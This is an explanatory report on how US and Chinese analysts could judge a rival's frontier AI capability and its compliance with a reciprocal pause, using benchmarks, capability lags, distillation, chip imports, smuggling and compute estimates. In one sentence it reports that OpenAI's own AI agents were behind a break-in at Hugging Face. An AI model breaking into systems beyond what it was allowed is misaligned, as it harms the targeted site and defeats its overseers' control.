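# Judging whether a rival has paused: intelligence estimates of AI capability and reciprocal pause decisions

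## What would each side have to know for a reciprocal pause to work?

A reciprocal pause is a halt or slowdown in frontier AI development that one party keeps only if a rival does the same. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, including unreleased ones. The parties could be companies or states, and the pair discussed most often is the United States and China. Some proposed pauses would begin on a fixed date, while others would begin or end at a trigger, meaning an agreed or self-declared condition such as a rival's model reaching a certain level of skill. As of early December 2026, Washington and Beijing have no reciprocal pause in force. Anyone who wants one will need an estimate of the rival, which is a judgement about what it has built and is doing, made from incomplete evidence and with stated uncertainty.

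*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an early version of the idea that applied only to companies. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a failed test would trigger the pause. For that to work, the other developers have to hear of the failure and believe it.

In 2026 the more common word is "pacing", which people use for several different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used it to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He insisted that pacing does not mean halting training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by its result, the date when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese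 AI?* separates limits on development inputs, such as computing power, from longer waits before release. It does not count the waits as pacing, because capabilities keep growing out of public view. A foreign observer would have trouble telling these apart, because a company that has stopped training and one that is holding back a finished model both publish nothing.

### Two questions about a rival

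To confirm that a rival has paused, an observer has to establish that no frontier training is happening anywhere the rival controls, including at sites the observer has never heard of. Detecting one forbidden training run is enough to show that the rival hasn't paused, but no number of inactive sites is enough to show that it has.

Each side would have to know whether its rival has reached a given capability. One good demonstration can be enough to show that it has, such as a public model that passes the agreed test. Showing that it has not means proving a negative, which is about as hard as showing that the rival has stopped. The main difficulty is defining the level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets such a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could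 replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and finds it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. A foreign agency would need a great deal of inside information to apply either test.

Even developers struggle to judge what their own models can do. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two months later it clarified the new threshold because readers could not tell whether "double the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic could give only a hedged answer even with full access to its own model and logs, so an intelligence service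 assessing a foreign model from outside will do worse.

A party that judges for itself whether it has reached the trigger for a pause also has an incentive not to say so, and the incentive grows with what the party would lose by pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because reaching the old thresholds triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

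### Capability, activity and intention

A rival's capability is what its systems can do, or what it could build with the chips, people and data it has. Its activity is what it is doing now, and its intention is what it plans to do next. People often confuse the three, usually by inferring intention from capability, but evidence about one may be of very little use for judging the others.

A company might have a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, using 60,000 to train its next frontier model and 40,000 to answer customers' queries. If it joined a pause, it could shut down the training run and give the freed chips to customers, safety tests and small experiments. The company would have ended the one activity the pause forbids, but its capability would be unchanged, its cooling plant would still run, and the data centre would draw roughly the same power. An observer using satellite images would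 see no change, either then or if the company quietly started training again a month later. In a similar case in late 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks while smaller internal research continued (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

Capability looks like the most solid of the three, but a pause can change it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. These figures come from one outside analysis and could be well off. If they are roughly right, an American pause would also slow China down, and an analyst who assumed China would keep its earlier pace would overstate the threat.

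Intentions can change faster than anyone can build a data centre. On 24 September 2026, before a summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. The next day, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A Chinese analyst who used these public statements to estimate American intentions would have had to revise the estimate within a day.

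### Estimates made alone, and agreed verification

A state can watch a rival without its cooperation, using satellites and intercepted signals (which arms controllers call national technical means), spies, public records and the rival's own products. Verification means judging compliance with an agreement, often with access or data that the monitored party has agreed to provide. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sorts the available methods in much the same way, into unilateral and bilateral ones. The distinction matters most when judging whether a rival has stopped. In the data-centre example, someone with access to the company's job records could learn in an afternoon what the satellite could not detect.

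Some access of this kind has begun between companies. Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, outside specialists with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, and called them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had started working with such evaluators by November. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access is already narrower in practice than what was promised, because even a company that wants to be open has intellectual property to protect.

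The objection is stronger between the two governments. Asked in September about cooperating with China on AI, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). If that remains the American position, each side will have to rely mostly on its own estimates. Researchers at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommend using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures now, so that leaders have the option if they later want it.

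However good its evidence, an intelligence agency can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is wrongly concluding that a rival is cheating or has reached a trigger, and a miss is failing to detect either one. Both kinds of error can wreck a pause, and with the same evidence an agency can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. For example, an agency that reports every unexplained surge in power use will have few misses but many false alarms.

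Judging whether a rival has paused is especially prone to false alarms because the judgment must be repeated for as long as the pause lasts. Suppose an agency reviews an honest rival every month and wrongly reports cheating one time in twenty. If the monthly errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over a two-year pause is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent.

### Who makes the estimates

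Intelligence agencies have the secret evidence. In the United States, their most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a written judgement agreed by all the agencies, with dissents recorded. Government testing bodies work more openly. In written testimony to a House committee, Anthropic's co-founder Clark (2025) said the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, including in AI from China and other adversaries. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Among private research groups, Epoch AI publishes figures on computing power, data centres and model performance that anybody can check.

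AI companies also test each other's products. Clark's testimony drew on Anthropic's evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes how American companies have joined officials in accusing Chinese firms of unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These American companies know the technology better than most governments do, but they also sell competing products and lobby on export rules, so their estimates of Chinese rivals are expert testimony from an interested party.

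Anyone with access to a model can test what it is able to do, but those tests can't show whether its developer is training another one.

### The conditional promises of 2026

Until version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic had committed to bring the risks of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now reasons that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. In the July version, the appendix's "Commitments Related to Competitors" aim to keep the company in line with those recommendations where it "can be confident" that other relevant developers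 are doing the same. Before these commitments apply, someone at Anthropic has to judge what other companies are doing internally and how much confidence is enough.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old version had made it easy to think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, although it had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. Critics see such conditions as a way to avoid pausing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's post, dismisses an Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did so as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival never will. That seems too quick, since a conditional promise does give others a reason to act. But the critic has a point about evidence, because a company that would rather not pause can always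 say it is not yet confident that its rivals have paused, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise.

In July, more than 1,300 staff of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", shortly after OpenAI found that its own AI agents were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to IFP's summary, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reported the experts' reasoning that no company can credibly slow down by itself, so the laboratories want government-backed rules and some way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. American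 companies and policymakers fear that if they slow down alone, China will take the lead.

Amodei's September essay made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps, "to the extent this is possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his condition that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In the sequel of 30 November he went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. thezvi responded by asking whether he would favour a pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, much of the disagreement is about whether anybody could tell that the others had stopped.

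The US and Chinese governments have moved less than the headlines suggest. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. It is meant for urgent communication about AI incidents, and they left the details for November. A hotline can help clear up a false alarm, but it doesn't let either side see into the other's data centres. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed at Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding.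 KJZZ found no announcement of what the "joint guardrails" would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

A pause would also need terms that China could accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. A pause that froze both countries at their current levels would be the kind of deal he says China will refuse. The two countries could instead let China reach an agreed level before both stop. That deal would depend on the United States knowing when China had reached the level, and China would have a strong incentive to hide that it had and keep going.

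## What do a rival's released models reveal about its best systems?

A rival's released models are the easiest evidence to get about it. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. The leading American models are closed, so outsiders can only send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can block those requests. American agencies can therefore examine Chinese models more closely than Chinese agencies can examine American ones.

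Testers usually express the comparison as a capability lag, the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another matching it. If the US and Chinese governments agreed to stop once Chinese models reached a certain level, someone would have to measure when that happened, and both governments would have to accept the result.

### How testers measure a lag

To measure how far a follower lags behind a leader, a tester gives both sides' models the same tasks and combines each model's results into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the release date of the follower's new model and T is the date when the leader first had a model that scored as well.

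Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen just short of that in August 2025, with 150.00, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it on 18 November 2025, with 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind on this index.

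That figure is imprecise. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 (158.22), which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch recalculates all the scores many times on resampled test results and compares the models within each round. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of the rounds. By that lenient rule, open models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and late May 2026. If Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the average would be six months.

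Epoch also averages over every day of the period, because the lag keeps growing between the follower's releases. By 28 May, Kimi K2.6 was 191 days behind the November mark, although neither model had changed. Measuring only on the follower's release days would understate its average lag.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the probability that model *i* solves task *j* as

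p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of success.

On this scale GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times worse, so it has roughly a 7 per cent chance of success, compared with about 18 per cent for Opus 4.6. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, and CAISI reported that interval as the lag.

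### The estimates of 2026

The four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for open models is slightly longer than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI also compared countries, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The open-model and country comparisons cover different periods and different models. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, while Meta, an American company, has released open ones.

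UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only cyber skills and puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated networks by themselves. The attack on the best-known network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

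GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June, was the strongest open model in both tests. CAISI also examined it in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). There are six estimates of the model's lag, drawn from these tests, Z.ai's own claim, and yaroslavvb's calculation from the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

| Test | American model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
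|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

If a pause were triggered by a Chinese model matching Claude Opus 4.6, the trigger date would be 16 June based on UK AISI's short tasks. But GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks, and it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software test. A government could therefore cite an official result whether or not it wanted to pause.

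UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 was behind. Their overall cyber score for it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

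More recent figures are mostly larger. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as the best open model on cyber tasks, six to seven months behind. A month earlier Epoch had found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the general gap, earlier estimated at three to six months, could grow to nine. This forecast by a technology news site relies partly on a six-to-seven-month figure from Epoch, which the article presents as a gap in intelligence but which seems to be the October result for cyber tasks.

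CAISI's six to eight months is probably the best of these estimates for the overall gap. CAISI chose its DeepSeek tests before seeing the results, included private ones and explained its method. But it isn't neutral. The Trump administration's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, calls it a key part of efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". UK AISI found the same four-month gap for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks, which is reassuring, but the two institutes work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent of each other.

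### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. CAISI found no lag between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on advanced high school competition mathematics problems, where both scored 96 per cent. But when CAISI asked the models to rewrite software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Kimi K3 also had mixed results. It beat the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A week later the two government institutes reported that it had scored 32 per cent on writing software exploits, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running code of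 the attacker's choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Both results can be right, since building a web page and breaking into a browser require largely different skills.

Some tests are also contaminated, meaning that their questions or answers were in a model's training data. Even without contamination, a developer can train with the well-known public tests in mind. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that its own figures may therefore understate the gap.

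DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much this might matter. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and about eight months behind on CAISI's. In software engineering, it trailed Opus 4.6 by five percentage points on a public benchmark and by 16 on CAISI's private one. Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests involve different kinds of work. The model was also well behind on CAISI's hacking challenges, even though those are public.

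A model's score also depends on the test settings, and is usually higher with more time to reason, a larger budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that the model reads and writes) and a well-chosen prompt. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published results, to rule out a faulty installation that would have lowered its scores. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

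Safeguards can distort the comparison in the other direction. CAISI tested several American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions block some requests, so a Chinese agency that had only those versions might conclude that American models are worse at hacking than they are.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April, Caixin Global (2026) reported. In the autumn, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent early in the year. The 3 per cent figure, reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, comes from a benchmark on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. But in late November, Tom's Hardware gave scores of 47 for the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index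 and 65 for the best American one, a gap of 28 per cent. New American models and changes to that index explain some of the difference between these estimates. The rest is probably because the indexes contain different tasks.

A government needs to know how fast the leader is improving to estimate how much time a capability gap represents. Epoch AI puts the gap between open and closed models at eight ECI points. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which gaining eight points takes about seven months. At the six points a year that Epoch measured for models without step-by-step reasoning, the same gain would take 16 months.

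Rankings are an even worse guide to a rival's best systems. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because other companies had released new models.

A lag also describes the past, because it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level. UK AISI makes this point about the lag of four to seven months that it found. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that the institute had seen, and the lag can't be used to predict how soon an open model will repeat them.

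### When the rival has learned from your own models

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese AI developers of distilling advanced American models. The agencies called the activity aggressive, malicious and targeted, according to the Korea Times.

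The agencies may well be right, but their job is to protect American technology from foreign rivals, and some of their evidence presumably comes from American companies that would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Evidence that a company copied the outputs of American models also doesn't establish how much of its own models' skill came from copying.

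If a pause begins when a Chinese model reaches a dangerous level of skill, how the model acquired that skill doesn't matter, because a hacker can use a distilled model as easily as any other. Distillation matters more when an analyst tries to predict what the developer could do without help. ChinaTalk tried to measure this by estimating that the Chinese lag would roughly double if developers couldn't follow American work so closely.

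Distillation could also leave a model strong in commonly tested skills and weak elsewhere. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in writing exploits. This is somewhat plausible, because safeguards on the public American models block some cyber work, which leaves less of it to copy. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation very well, since CAISI found it closer to the American frontier on cyber tasks than overall.

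American companies have now made distillation harder, and the effect on Chinese models might show how much they depended on it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. But Chinese companies also lost access to rented chips at about the same time. If their models fall further behind over the next year, analysts won't be able to tell from test scores alone how much each change contributed.

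### What developers hold back

A released model puts a lower bound on the capability of its developer's best system. If the model passes a test fairly, the developer has a system at least that good at the tested tasks and may have a better one in-house. Epoch notes that, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. If a released model was distilled from another company's, its developer might not have been able to get that far alone.

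A lag between two public models can be wrong in either direction, since both sides may hold models back. If the leader's version was ready *a* months before its release and the follower's was ready *b* months before, then

true lag = public lag + *a* − *b*

Kimi K2.6's public lag behind Gemini 3 Pro was five months. Suppose Google had held Gemini 3 Pro for three months before releasing it, and Moonshot had held Kimi K2.6 for one. The true lag would then be seven months. If Google had waited one month and Moonshot three, the true lag would be three months. Outsiders rarely know the real waiting times.

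The waiting times could change once a pause was near. Under a deal that let China reach an agreed level of capability before both sides stopped, a Chinese developer close to that level could keep its best model private and continue training. The gap between its released models and American ones would grow, and American analysts might read this as evidence that China was falling behind.

### What a release can show about a pause

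A new model released after a pause starts can look like cheating even when the developer has complied. The developer may have finished training before the pause and spent the following months on safety tests, or it may have improved an old model with methods the pause allows. An observer can't call the release a breach without knowing when the main training run took place, and the release date doesn't show that.

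Analysts can roughly estimate how much computing power went into training an open-weight model from its size, which they can see in the released parameters, and an estimate of how much data it was trained on. Epoch puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and rates the figure "likely". It rates its estimate for the closed GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, only "speculative". If a pause set a limit on training compute, analysts could judge fairly well whether an open model had exceeded it, but they would learn nothing about a larger model that the developer had not released.

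A lack of releases is harder to interpret. Between April and September 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba released or previewed at least six notable models, about one a month. If releases came at random at that rate, the chance of three months without any would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Companies do not time their releases at random, so the real chance is probably higher. Still, a gap that long across all four companies would suggest that something had changed.

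If a rival's companies stopped releasing models, an observer could not tell why from the silence alone. The companies might have stopped training, had a large run fail, run short of chips, or continued training in secret. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, and from outside such a delay would look much like the first months of a pause. Suppose an analyst thinks a halt and secret training are equally likely, and expects no releases in either case. When releases stop, the two remain equally likely, so a rival that had honestly stopped training could not prove it by releasing nothing.

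## What do chip imports, power use and satellite images reveal?

Training an AI model takes chips, electricity and a building, even if the developer keeps the finished model to itself. These leave traces in company accounts, customs records, power grids and satellite images, which analysts use to estimate how large a training run a rival could carry out. The traces are much weaker evidence about whether the rival is carrying one out.

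### Counting China's chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count can mislead, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in frontier training. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures for the same categories come to about 1.4 million H100e, so treating the 4.6 million chips as H100s would overstate China's computing power more than threefold.

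ChinaTalk adds up four sources of chips and gives a 90 per cent range for each.

| Source of chips | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

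Legal purchases are the best documented, because Nvidia and its American competitor AMD are public companies that disclose a good deal about their sales to China in filings. But a licensing decision can quickly make estimates of these purchases out of date. ChinaTalk left out pending orders for Nvidia's H200, a chip about as fast as the H100, because nobody had confirmed them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips alone would more than double ChinaTalk's total.

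Customs records can understate how many chips a country takes in. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) notes that the United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips, about 3 per cent of world imports, although it must take in around 15 per cent of global production. Most of the rest presumably arrive inside phones, servers and other finished goods, which customs officers record under other headings. Analysts can learn more by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though some of it could have other causes, such as the two countries classifying the same shipments differently.

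Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left for China illegally, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000, and the rest may or may not be in China.

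Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, the true amount would be 10 times what investigators have found if the share is 10 per cent, and 1.25 times if it is 80 per cent. For the Chinese side of the trade, Epoch multiplied an estimated number of dealers by each dealer's yearly sales, which could range from about 200 to 12,000 chips.

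Estimating from the export end gives a median of 530,000 H100e, and estimating from the Chinese end gives 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's lower median falls well inside that range, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both draw on an earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a security think tank, that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. A single court case can also change the figures substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when it took account of the Supermicro charges. In September C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a count of diverted chips from six months of government records. The count includes only chips that the documents name explicitly, and C4ADS thinks it almost certainly understates the true volume.

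Analysts gauge Chinese chip production by combining company reports with estimates of factory output. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, a total close to the 1.25 million that ChinaTalk counts. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of China's market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. He said Huawei was expected to produce 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and that its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000.

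Whether the factories can produce that many depends on their scarcest input. Chan thinks it is advanced manufacturing capacity, because China can't buy the best lithography machines and too many of its chips come out faulty. Epoch AI emphasises high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Both infer output from factory capacity, as American analysts did when they overestimated Soviet bomber production in the 1950s. But a large error would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

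### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk calls rented computing power "the mother of all uncertainties". A Chinese company can lease chips in Malaysia or the United States without importing anything, and American export rules generally allow this. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. It therefore built its estimate from reports of individual sites and added an allowance for unreported ones. The most important reported site is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

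ChinaTalk's range for smuggling spans a factor of seven, compared with three for rental, but its range for rental is probably too narrow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The upper bound seems to be based on the assumption that Chinese companies rent nearly all the compute American laboratories leave free, so it is a ceiling rather than a plausible estimate. Even so, rental is the only term in the count that could be wrong by millions of H100e.

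ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use these chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the foreign sites. A reader disputed this, probably rightly, since a run entirely inside one Malaysian data centre needs to exchange little data with China. If so, a Chinese developer could break a pause without using any chips in China. Washington could reduce this uncertainty on its own, because American companies own much of the rented capacity and Congress could require them to report who their customers are.

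A second ChinaTalk author estimated the total from the computing power that China's models need for training and serving users, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared results only after both had finished. Epoch estimates from customs data that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is about 9 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. These matches are encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude and would be shocked if its number were much more accurate than that.

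### From chips to a training run

To convert chips into a limit on training, an analyst multiplies their number by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation), and by the length of the run. The result is in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that make up training compute. For 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the sum is

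100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the rival has half as many chips as estimated, the answer is about 1.6 × 10²⁶, and if it has twice as many, the answer is about 6.2 × 10²⁶. Errors in the other three numbers change the answer in the same proportion.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At the same utilisation, the data centre could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than seven times Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. It could repeat the training of DeepSeek V4 Pro in under two days. In practice it would need longer, because Huawei's chips may not reach their advertised speed and long runs suffer interruptions, but even at a tenth of that rate the DeepSeek run would take less than three weeks.

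Chip counts reveal little about whether China is keeping to a pause, because it already has enough chips to repeat its best-known training runs many times over. That would remain true throughout the pause unless the deal also took chips out of service.

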